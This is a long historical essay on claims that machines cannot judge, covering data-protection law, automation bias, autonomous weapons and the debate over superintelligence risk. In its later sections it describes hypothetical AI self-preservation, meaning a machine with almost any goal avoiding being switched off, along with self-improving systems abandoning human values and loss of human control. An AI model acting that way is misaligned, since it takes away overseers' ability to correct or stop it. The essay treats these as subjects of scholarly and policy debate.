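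Other readers agreed with Searle about machine minds but were not reassured. Ned O'Gorman, a professor of communication, wrote in The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that people already treat computers as if they had beliefs and desires, and that this was a greater danger than any future superintelligence. Luciano Floridi, whose book *The 4th Revolution* had been criticised in Searle's review, replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He agreed that the smart technologies of the time could not think, calling them "no cleverer than a toaster". He wrote that the pressing problem was what people's surroundings were gradually enabling them to achieve.

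## Claims that machines cannot judge, in law and war

O'Gorman and Floridi worried about what people were already handing over to ordinary computers. Joseph Weizenbaum had raised a similar worry in 1976, after watching people react to one of his own programs. He claimed that machines cannot judge, and claims of that kind have more clearly influenced the law than any argument about understanding or consciousness.

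### Weizenbaum and ELIZA

In the mid-1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist's first interview with a patient. It picked out keywords in what a person typed and turned their own phrases into questions. According to Angus's *Wisdom and Machines* (1979), Weizenbaum saw ELIZA as the solution to a limited problem and argued that there could be no general solution to making computers understand everyday talk, because such talk depends on its context. Many people still believed that ELIZA was a general solution.

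Other reactions shocked him more. People wanted to talk to the program in private, and therapists suggested using such programs for treatment, as a lecture slide in the University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum* records. Some of his colleagues predicted cheap automated therapy for everyone, a hope that the astronomer Carl Sagan shared, according to The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*

Weizenbaum replied in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) by distinguishing deciding from choosing. In Just Tech's summary of the book, deciding is a computation that somebody could eventually program, while choosing is the product of judgement, which takes in things outside mathematics, such as emotions.

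The book contains two arguments for keeping computers away from such choices. In a line that The New Republic quotes, Weizenbaum reasoned that nobody yet knew how to make a computer wise, so people should not yet hand over "tasks that demand wisdom". This argument would no longer apply if someone found a way. His second argument was that some acts of thought "ought to be attempted only by humans", however intelligent machines become, as Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes him. He was willing to think of a computer as a kind of animal, but he thought its intelligence would always be alien to human concerns because it would not have lived a human life.

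McCarthy had challenged Weizenbaum to say what judges know that nobody could tell a computer. Any list of such knowledge would give programmers something to work on. Weizenbaum called the question itself obscene. A defendant can reasonably want to be sentenced by a person who is answerable for the sentence and lives under the same laws, and better software cannot provide that. So even if machines can judge, it may still be true that they ought not to. That claim needs its own moral defence, including an account of what is lost if the machine would have judged better.

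Weizenbaum also wanted people to avoid, or at least approach with the utmost caution, any use of computers with irreversible side effects that nobody could entirely foresee. He quoted Wiener's 1960 warning about machines that outrun their operators' understanding, and thought large programs had already done so. This argument is about safety in general and does not depend on the claim about wisdom.

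Joseph Weizenbaum distrusted moral objections presented as technical ones. The University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason* retells his story of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They thought a moral objection would not be enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines as an alternative.

### Therapy in Illinois

In August 2025 Illinois restricted AI therapy, the use of computers that had first alarmed Weizenbaum. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act bars anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. Therapists may use AI for scheduling and, with the client's consent, for notes, but not to make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

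The legislators said they wanted to protect people from unqualified providers, a reason that applies equally to human amateurs, so they did not have to decide whether a machine could be a good therapist. There was already some evidence that a machine could help. In a trial that Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth published in March 2025, 210 adults either used a purpose-built therapy chatbot called Therabot or were put on a waiting list. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety.

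Staff watched the conversations for signs of danger, so the trial provides little evidence about unsupervised use of general chatbots. It also compared the program with a waiting list, not a human therapist. But if later trials show that a supervised program works as well as a therapist, the Illinois rule will keep it from people who cannot find or afford a therapist.

### From France's data law to the EU AI Act

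Before Weizenbaum's book appeared, French officials had already claimed that machines cannot judge. In 1974 the press and public reacted angrily to SAFARI, a plan to identify each person by a single number across all public files, and the government set up a commission to propose safeguards.

The Commission informatique et libertés (1975) stated outright that some nuances of finesse, feeling and morality would always remain foreign to the machine, however perfected it became. It said people should use computers to inform and prepare their decisions and then exercise their own judgement, and that relying entirely on the machine to assess human situations would be an abdication.

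The commission's second reason, which does not depend on that limit, was that computers had a worrying reputation for never being wrong. A computer could catch contradictions in its data, but it could not be surprised by a conclusion that was logical but biased or unjust. The conclusion would still carry authority, and whoever had used the computer would usually have an interest in invoking that authority.

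The commission saw the same danger in the computer models that governments were starting to use for planning. It warned that the responsible official could not examine a model's workings and had only common sense to set against it, so power would pass to the specialists. The commission wanted officials never to rely on a model's conclusions alone, and to answer questions from experts appointed by a supervisory body. It also wanted the models' builders to disclose their data and reasoning.

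The commission had found few actual violations of liberty by computer in France, but it recommended acting in advance because most of the remedies would take effect only gradually.

The resulting law of January 1978 barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's conduct on an automated profile. Government offices and companies could use such a profile in a decision, but not as the only basis for it. Kayser-Bril (2019), in *France*, overstates this as an unconditional ban on automated decisions. He also reports that police felt only loosely bound by the law, and that a parliamentary review in 2011 found that over a quarter of their databases had never received legal authorisation. France kept the stricter rule for courts when it revised the law in 2018, as the wording of *Amendement n° CL104* (Forteza, 2018) shows.

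*Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) traces Article 15 of the EU's 1995 data protection directive to the French law. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely on automated processing" of data meant to evaluate things such as their creditworthiness or performance at work.

In 1990 the European Commission wanted people to have some part in decisions that mattered to them, instead of leaving institutions to judge them by their "data shadow". In its amended proposal, it feared that a computer's output would look so objective that a human decision-maker would give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. It expected more sophisticated software to make this worse. These explanations, which Bygrave quotes, do not repeat the French claim about finesse and feeling. Bygrave thinks one can also read a concern for human dignity into the Commission's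 remarks.

Dignity was part of European law before computers were. In *Digital Humanism*, Celeste and De Gregorio interpret the EU's rules as placing dignity above machines. They open with a line from Bremen's 1947 constitution that ranks the human being above technology and the machine. Its drafters did not need a theory of what computers could do to make that ranking.

The drafting history is therefore mixed evidence of what lawmakers relied on. The claim that machines can never judge appears plainly in the French report. By the time the rule reached Brussels, the main written reasons were participation and the fear that people would defer to machines, a concern that grows more pressing as machines improve.

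Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, keeps the rule. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws, but under the contract and consent exceptions the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. In a 2023 ruling on the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice closed a loophole by holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. One remaining controversy, according to De Cooman, is whether a human check has to be effective or can be merely nominal.

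The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or policing. Providers must design them so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Under the preamble, AI may assist judges, but a human must make the final decision. It mentions dignity and autonomy, as well as the practical aim of letting people control the system.

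### Formulas against experts

Seventy years of evidence counts against defending these rules on the ground that people judge better. That evidence begins with Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which compared experts with formulas. The largest later review, by William Grove and colleagues in 2000, covered 136 studies of predictions in medicine, psychology and related areas. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. Experts did worse relative to formulas when they had interviewed the person.

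In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had judged from test scores whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, and on average the formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. One reason is that a formula, unlike a tired or distracted person, weighs the same facts in the same way every time.

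Meehl knew the best argument against relying on formulas, which is that they can miss an unusual fact that a person would notice. A formula may correctly predict every week that a certain professor will go to the cinema, but anyone who hears that the professor has broken a leg will know better. Dreyfus's example of the horse with an allergy to goldenrod makes the same point, and the weakness is real. The studies suggest, however, that experts find such exceptions far more often than they occur, and that overriding the formula loses more accuracy than it gains.

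In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared a computer program with judges in New York City, who decide which defendants to jail before trial. The program predicted which defendants would fail to return to court. In simulations, following its predictions could have cut such failures by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more failures. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Even a much smaller gain would mean that many people are in jail because a judge, rather than the program, made the decision.

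Machines do not always predict behavior better than people do. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending, against people recruited online. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time. The recruits, who read a short description of each defendant, were right about 63% of the time individually and 67% when their answers were pooled. A formula using only age and number of past convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

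In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds it puzzling that legislators insist most strongly on human involvement where the stakes are highest, despite evidence that automation works there. She argues that the law may sometimes have to prohibit human intervention. Her argument is strong where everyone agrees on the outcome to predict and can check it later. But a criminal sentence also expresses a judgment about what an offender deserves, and Meehl's evidence does not cover that part of a judge's work because no later event shows whether the judgment was correct.

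### Can people correct machines?

Most of the laws leave the machine in place and add a person to check it. This protects people only if the checker notices the machine's errors.

Linda Skitka and colleagues tested this in 1999 with students who monitored a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave an instruction that their other instruments showed to be wrong, they followed it about 65% of the time.

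Professionals do better, but not by enough to be reassuring. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that a person and a machine working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the machine, and to hurt when the machine was better. As machines improve, they will be the better of the two in more cases.

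Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe a mistake they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers notice something an algorithm does badly, add a human who does it well, and assume the combination will have the strengths of both. In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. He thought the policies could do harm by making faulty systems look acceptable and shifting blame to the people overseeing them.

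Article 22 is open to the same criticism. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that nobody has said how to judge the quality of a human review. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) considers the reasons for the right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". He wants the law to promote human agency by other means as well.

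That verdict is too sweeping when applied to dignity and accountability. A reviewer who rarely catches errors still gives the applicant someone to argue with and a court someone to question. But a nominal human check is weak protection against a machine's mistakes, and a government that counts it as strong protection is less prepared than it believes. The 1975 French commission foresaw this problem, and its proposals on disclosure and expert questioning address it better than only requiring that a human make the decision.

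### Computers and nuclear war in the 1980s

Claims that machines cannot judge entered military debate through people who built computer systems. Terry Winograd's block-moving program SHRDLU had been the favourite counterexample to Dreyfus, but Winograd came to agree with much of what Dreyfus said. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores argued that a computer can never make a commitment or be responsible for its consequences, and can only convey the commitments of its designers.

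Winograd was also a founder and later president of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which grew out of discussions at a Xerox laboratory in 1981. CPSR opposed the plans for battlefield AI in DARPA's billion-dollar computing programme of 1983. One of its members, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, explained that even a program that meets its specification can fail, because its designers rely on a model of the world that may leave something out, and testing the program against that model will not reveal the omission. In October 1960 an American early-warning radar in Greenland reported a massive missile attack when the moon rose over Norway, because the designers' model had left out the moon's echo.

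A Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, faced a similar failure in September 1983, when a satellite system reported five American missiles. He correctly judged the alarm false, partly because a real attack would have involved many more. The incident is the best-known case of a person correcting a machine in a high-stakes situation.

The most influential technical objection came from David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked for the US Navy and did not oppose military research. In 1985 he resigned from a panel advising on software for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles.

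- Engineers can trust a bridge after a few tests because a small change in load produces a small change in behaviour. Software has no such continuity, so one wrong symbol can cause total failure and a passed test says little about untested cases.
- Large programs become dependable only through long use and repair. Nobody could test SDI under realistic conditions before a nuclear war, and a battle lasting minutes would leave no time to fix anything.
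- The programmers would not know the enemy's weapons and decoys in advance, so they could not write a reliable specification. Mathematical proof that a program meets its specification would not help if the specification was wrong.
- AI would not help either, because its programs rested on rules of thumb that worked in some cases and failed unpredictably in others.

Parnas accepted that the software might work, but argued that nobody could have good reason to trust it beforehand, so the country could not safely give up its other defences. Wiener had made the related point in 1960 that nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars.

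The rest of the panel disagreed and reported that the software was feasible if designers split the system into loosely connected parts that could fail separately. In 1988, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment came closer to Parnas's view, judging that the system had a significant probability of failing catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. Parnas did not stop SDI, which the government funded until 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, but he did change the debate. Officials assessing the system now had to consider whether anyone could trust the software, as well as whether anyone could write it.

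### Autonomous weapons

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. Few such weapons existed, and the groups wanted a ban before armies came to depend on them.

*Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argued that machines could not make the judgements that the laws of war require. Soldiers must distinguish civilians from fighters and weigh expected civilian deaths against military advantage. The report gave the example of a frightened mother who runs towards a soldier, shouting at her two children, who are playing with toy guns. A person could recognise her fear, but a robot might register only three people, two of them armed. The report also argued that machines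 lack the compassion that sometimes stops soldiers from killing, and that nobody could fairly be held to account for what a machine did.

Two days later the US Department of Defense issued a directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by such weapons. The department had already been working on the directive, so the report did not cause it. The directive's stated aim was to reduce the risk of failures that could lead to unintended attacks.

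Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had already argued against a ban by comparing robots with actual soldiers. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about 10% admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily, and only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. A robot need not fear for its life or want revenge, so it could hold fire for longer. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned attack against rules drawn from the laws of war and block any that broke them. He favoured a moratorium until robots could do better than people.

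The survey shows how low the human standard can be, but not that a robot would meet it. The governor can veto an attack on a civilian only if the robot has already recognised the civilian, which was the difficulty in the example of the mother. But machines may learn to do this. Campaigners who base their case on what machines cannot do risk ending up like the scientists in Weizenbaum's story, because an engineer can refute them by building a better weapon. Their argument about accountability would still hold if such a weapon were built.

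Keeping a person in charge has not always prevented disaster in war. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. In the British case, the system had classified the aircraft as a hostile missile, and the battery's crew, with little time to decide, accepted the classification and fired.

The 2012 report helped start a diplomatic process. Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Stop Killer Robots campaign in 2013, and in 2014 states began discussing autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The talks have produced no binding rules in more than a decade. A review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention's 128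 members decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The members instead told a group of experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

By then the public case for a treaty relied less on claims about what machines cannot do. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned before the conference that inaction would leave civilians exposed to rapidly advancing military technologies. In *ICRC president*, a speech to the UN Security Council, Spoljaric (2026), the head of the International Committee of the Red Cross, rejected any weapon that would put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. Jurist reports that, among the opponents, Russia maintained that existing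 law already covers these weapons and the United States preferred voluntary norms, positions that did not require either country to show that machines can judge.

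## How warnings about superintelligence were answered, 2000 to 2019

From 2000 a few people began organised work on a more distant danger than autonomous weapons, that of losing control of machines far more intelligent than their makers. That year Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The subject reached a wide public only after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014 and Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates voiced similar fears.

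Scientists and officials gave four main answers: that superintelligence was impossible, that it was too far off to matter, that it would be harmless because a machine has no will of its own, and that the subject distracted people from more urgent problems. Only the first and third are impossibility arguments. People who called superintelligence distant accepted that it might come, and those who called it a distraction were making a judgement about priorities.

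### The 2009 panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. He set up a panel to consider where AI might lead. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who later became two of the best-known sceptics about AI risk.

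The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the dangers of altering genes. The biologists had paused their research shortly before meeting. The AI researchers did not share that urgency, because many of them found progress in their field disappointingly slow.

Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about "large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The subgroup that studied these questions suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists were comfortable. Horvitz and Selman described the outcomes as unlikely, not impossible. They did not give the scientists' reasons, so those are hard to judge.

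The panel's members agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" more exactly, so that they could estimate how likely one was. A different subgroup recommended research on criminal uses of AI before anyone had evidence of such crimes.

About five years later, the panel's other chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University, recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* a general feeling that there was "no high urgency for immediate action". The warnings had come from outside the field, and panel members found them too alarmist. By the time he wrote this, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. Selman attributed this advance to neural networks with far more data and computing power, and admitted that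 researchers had not predicted it. Faster progress was a reason to reconsider because the panel had relied largely on progress being slow, not on an argument that machines could never become dangerous.

In 2014 Horvitz persuaded Stanford University to host a study of AI's effects that would last a century and produce a report every five years. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) listed loss of control among the study's topics and asked what research could make it less likely. He wrote that "anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted". He also asked whether premature anxiety might slow or stop valuable AI research, a worry many of his colleagues shared.

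### Mars, autonomy and implausibility

In 2015 Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He meant that nobody could do useful work on overcrowding there when nobody had yet set foot on the planet. He did not claim that superintelligence was impossible.

Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, argued that superintelligence would have no will. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes him as saying that the popular fear is wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". He meant that people wrongly expect a clever machine to form its own goals. Samuel had given Wiener much the same answer in 1960, and Searle had just given it in his review of *Superintelligence*.

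Luciano Floridi combined several answers in "Should we be afraid of AI?", a 2016 essay in the online magazine Aeon. He made fun of both "Singularitarians", who expect and fear superintelligence, and "AItheists", who insist that computers can never think because they only manipulate symbols. He wrote that true AI is logically possible but "utterly implausible", because nobody has any idea how to begin building it. He also called the fear of it an irresponsible distraction for people in rich countries, who were forgetting the real evils of the world.

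Floridi granted that true AI was logically possible, but his practical advice was the same as if he had argued that it was impossible. Not knowing how to build something is a good reason to doubt that it will arrive soon, but a weak reason to be confident that it never will.

### Etzioni's survey of AI fellows

Etzioni tried to support his case with data. In March 2016 AAAI sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for long and significant contributions to the field. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies (41%).

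| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results that September in MIT Technology Review, under a headline saying that experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He combined the last two groups to get 92.5% and described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

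The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that the survey had not asked about any threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had counted him among the unworried. Bostrom also thought superintelligence might take longer than most experts expected, and his book did not depend on its being close. He had asked highly cited AI researchers about the danger directly. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity.

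Dafoe and Russell were right on the main point, because a person can expect something in 40 years and fear it now. Their own evidence, a survey by Bostrom and a co-author, was not strong either. Only 31% of the people approached across all groups replied, and people who care about a subject are more likely to answer questions about it.

The survey shows that doubts about how soon superintelligence would arrive were more common than doubts that it was possible. Only a quarter of the fellows who replied said "never", and the survey did not ask them why. An official who consulted these leading researchers would therefore mostly have heard that superintelligence was a long way off.

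Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He added that a new White House report had eased his concern about how the media were presenting Bostrom's work.

### The White House report of 2016

In 2016 the Obama administration held public workshops on AI, including one on safety and control, and received 161 responses to its request for public comments. The extracts in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) show that officials received all the usual answers to warnings about superintelligence.

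The US Chamber of Commerce wrote that people who fear rogue AI misunderstand what AI is, because they assume that machines can acquire "a will and consciousness" of their own. The Association for Computing Machinery's AI group thought superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, wanted to keep doomsday scenarios in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs".

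AAAI told the government that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence and that "false perceptions of threat" should not curtail research. Despite its doubts about superintelligence, it called for a new discipline of AI safety engineering and funding for it. It also suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in settings where people could not keep up. Some of these precautions went further than what MIRI requested.

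Nate Soares of MIRI answered the Chamber's argument in his own submission. He wrote that researchers, like Wiener, were worried about machines that pursue their programmed goals "all too well", not about "emergent consciousness".

The US government published its conclusions in October 2016 in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report opens with a letter from two senior White House advisers, who thought it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed broad human intelligence within 20 years. The council's technology committee judged that long-term fears of a superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy". By general AI it meant a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks.

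The committee's first reason was that general AI was at least decades away, a view it shared with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts. It noted that attempts to reach general AI by extending narrow systems had made little headway. Its second reason was that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It thought the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to address present problems of security, privacy and safety, while funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. It accepted that prudence required "some attention" to harmful superintelligence.

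Officials had access to the Chamber's argument about will but did not use it. They set long-term concerns aside because they thought the danger was distant and that preparing for it would look much the same as ordinary good policy.

The claim about timing was more confident than the evidence justified. The committee itself cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040, only 24 years away. That is hard to reconcile with "very unlikely" within 20 years. The claim about policy was more reasonable, since testing and computer security are useful whichever forecast is right. But it holds only if there is plenty of time. If it takes 30 years to learn how to control a superintelligence, a government that takes the danger seriously should spend much more on the problem from the start.

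President Obama assumed there would be time to respond. He told Wired magazine that it would be prudent to look for benchmarks that might show general intelligence approaching. If it emerged over three or five decades, he said, "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and work out what to do. The committee had asked researchers for such benchmarks, and their suggestions included a robot that could do all routine housework as well as a person, and a method for applying what a system learns in one task to many others.

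People who worried about superintelligence did not see the report as a defeat. MIRI called the result "very promising" and the recommendations reasonable. Soares had advised against broad regulation and asked instead for research, which the committee endorsed. Hibbard (2016) was less satisfied. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, he objected to the report's comparison of AI with mobile computing, and suspected that officials knew this was an understatement but did not want to alarm the public. The policy would probably have been similar even if no sceptic had written to the White House, because the leading safety organisations were not asking for a very different one.

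### The EU guidelines of 2018 and 2019

Sceptics had a more direct effect in Brussels. In June 2018 the European Commission set up an independent group to write ethics guidelines for AI and then recommend policies and investments (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). The group had 52 members.

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI included a section called "Potential longer-term concerns" in its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018). Its three examples were AI that has experiences, AI that makes and acts on its own moral judgements, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. The group put the probability of such developments at perhaps "very low" but said the harm could be very high, and recommended spending resources to reduce uncertainty about them. In a footnote, it warned that a self-improving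 system might stop sharing human values even if its designers had carefully built them in. The group described the section as "highly controversial" among its members and asked the public for comments.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, had argued for including these risks, although he too thought them very unlikely. Klöver and Fanta interviewed him and other members for *No red lines* after the final version appeared in April 2019. They report that Floridi and another member, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum, had threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. The article includes no comment from Floridi or Dignum.

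Klöver and Fanta write that the section was cut to a footnote, in which some members call superintelligence and artificial consciousness possible long-term risks and "many others consider this unrealistic". This slightly overstates the cut, because the final guidelines also kept a short paragraph on longer-term concerns, which calls for regular assessments. But they dropped the warning about self-improving systems and the recommendation to spend resources on understanding longer-term concerns.

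If the report about Floridi is accurate, this is the clearest case in these two decades of a philosopher's doubts about AI changing an official document. He had already argued in print that true AI was implausible and the subject a distraction, though neither argument claims that true AI is impossible. The loss was limited, because companies were free to ignore the guidelines and the draft had called only for research. The draft may have made rejection easier by listing artificial consciousness first among its examples. A member who found conscious machines fanciful could dismiss the whole section, although the warning about self-improving systems had nothing to do with consciousness.

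Metzinger's better-known complaint was about another deletion, that of the term "red lines", which he blamed on industry representatives. The red lines, which he and a colleague had drawn up, were uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as scoring citizens' behaviour. Companies and their lobby groups held 26 of the 52 seats. Ursula Pachl, who represented a European consumer organisation, agreed that industry members had played down the risks of AI. She said the head of Digitaleurope, a technology lobby group, had made sure the term was removed. The lobbyist declined to comment.

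Olle Häggström had helped Metzinger with some of the text that was cut from the guidelines. Häggström (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment and quoted his judgment that the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks had been destroyed. Metzinger still considered the guidelines the best in the world on the subject.

In *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the idea of "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. This belief did not make him less concerned about what future machines might do.

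### Russell and Yampolskiy on denial

By 2019 some people who worried about superintelligence had begun to study their critics. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on his book *Human Compatible*, Russell collected answers he had heard or read and described many of them as "denial". Some are as weak as he claims, such as the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. But Russell does not name anyone who made it, so readers cannot tell whether it was meant seriously.

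Russell's replies to named critics are more useful. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, had argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell answered that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, but that this has given them little protection against us. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society for its goals without understanding the problems it was causing people. Russell replied that a program might understand those problems and still disregard them, because nobody had made avoiding them one of its goals. This is a good answer to a claim of impossibility because it shows that the supposed contradiction does not exist.

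Russell was less fair to the Stanford study that Horvitz had founded. Its first report, in 2016, stated that there was no race of superhuman robots "on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell took this to mean that serious AI researchers were now calling human-level AI impossible, and he suspected tribalism. He was right that the sentence needed an argument and had none. But it was qualified with "probably", and it was about a race of superhuman robots, not human-level AI.

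He also left out part of Yann LeCun's case. LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, held that machines would not want to preserve themselves unless people built that desire in. Russell replied, much as Bostrom had argued, that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off. LeCun knew this argument and answered, in a passage quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), that engineers would have to be both extremely talented to build such an effective machine and extremely careless to leave out obvious safeguards. This is a claim about engineers, not about the limits of machines. Its weakness is that it assumes the safeguards are obvious, when Russell and others were saying that nobody yet knew how to design them.

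Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, surveyed a wider range of objections. He sorted them into six groups covering priorities, technical limits, the feasibility of safety work, ethics, bias and miscellaneous matters. The technical group includes "Superintelligence is Impossible" and "AI Can't be Conscious". He dismissed the claim about consciousness in one sentence as irrelevant to the risk. He also suggested causes of scepticism, including ignorance of the literature and researchers' financial interest in AI. He reported that senior researchers contacted him and a co-author about a paper on deliberately malicious AI because they feared its effect on research funding.

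Yampolskiy compares sceptics with people who deny climate change, but the comparison is weak. Climate scientists had measured warming, while Yampolskiy concedes that the evidence about future superintelligence is weaker and that "skepticism" is therefore a reasonable word for doubts about it. He accuses sceptics of rejecting a scientific consensus, but the consensus he cites is that of the AI safety community, which people generally join because they are worried. When sceptics cite the majority of AI researchers, he replies that voting does not decide scientific facts. He tells people who think superintelligence almost impossible that even a tiny probability outweighs their doubts when multiplied by the infinite value of the universe, but the same calculation would justify preparing for any imaginable catastrophe.

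His treatment of the 2009 panel is also misleading. He introduces it as an example just after describing "deniers" who reject any concern about AI, even about systems already in use. His quotation ends with the panel's scepticism about loss of control and omits the next sentence in Horvitz and Selman, which begins with "Nevertheless" and recommends more research on preventing unexpected behaviour. The panel had also spent much of its effort on more immediate dangers.

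### Nothing to study and poor forecasts

A better case for scepticism in the 2010s was that nobody had a superintelligent system to examine, or knew what one would look like. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski began *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on his site Idle Words, with the 1945 fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere by making nitrogen atoms fuse in a chain reaction. He called this fear legitimate. Physicists could investigate it because they knew roughly how much energy each reaction would release and how quickly a fireball would lose it. Nobody could do a similar calculation for an intelligence explosion. Cegłowski compared AI risk with string theory, which is interesting to think about but out of reach of experiment.

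The systems that existed at the time were plainly limited, though not reassuringly safe. Etzioni's institute had offered $50,000 for a program that could pass a science test for 13- and 14-year-olds. Thousands of teams entered, and according to Inverse none scored above 60%, even though the contest used only the multiple-choice questions. AlphaGo, the program that had beaten a Go champion, had learned from far more material than a student has when revising for an exam. Etzioni pointed out in Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us* that it had learned from 30 million positions.

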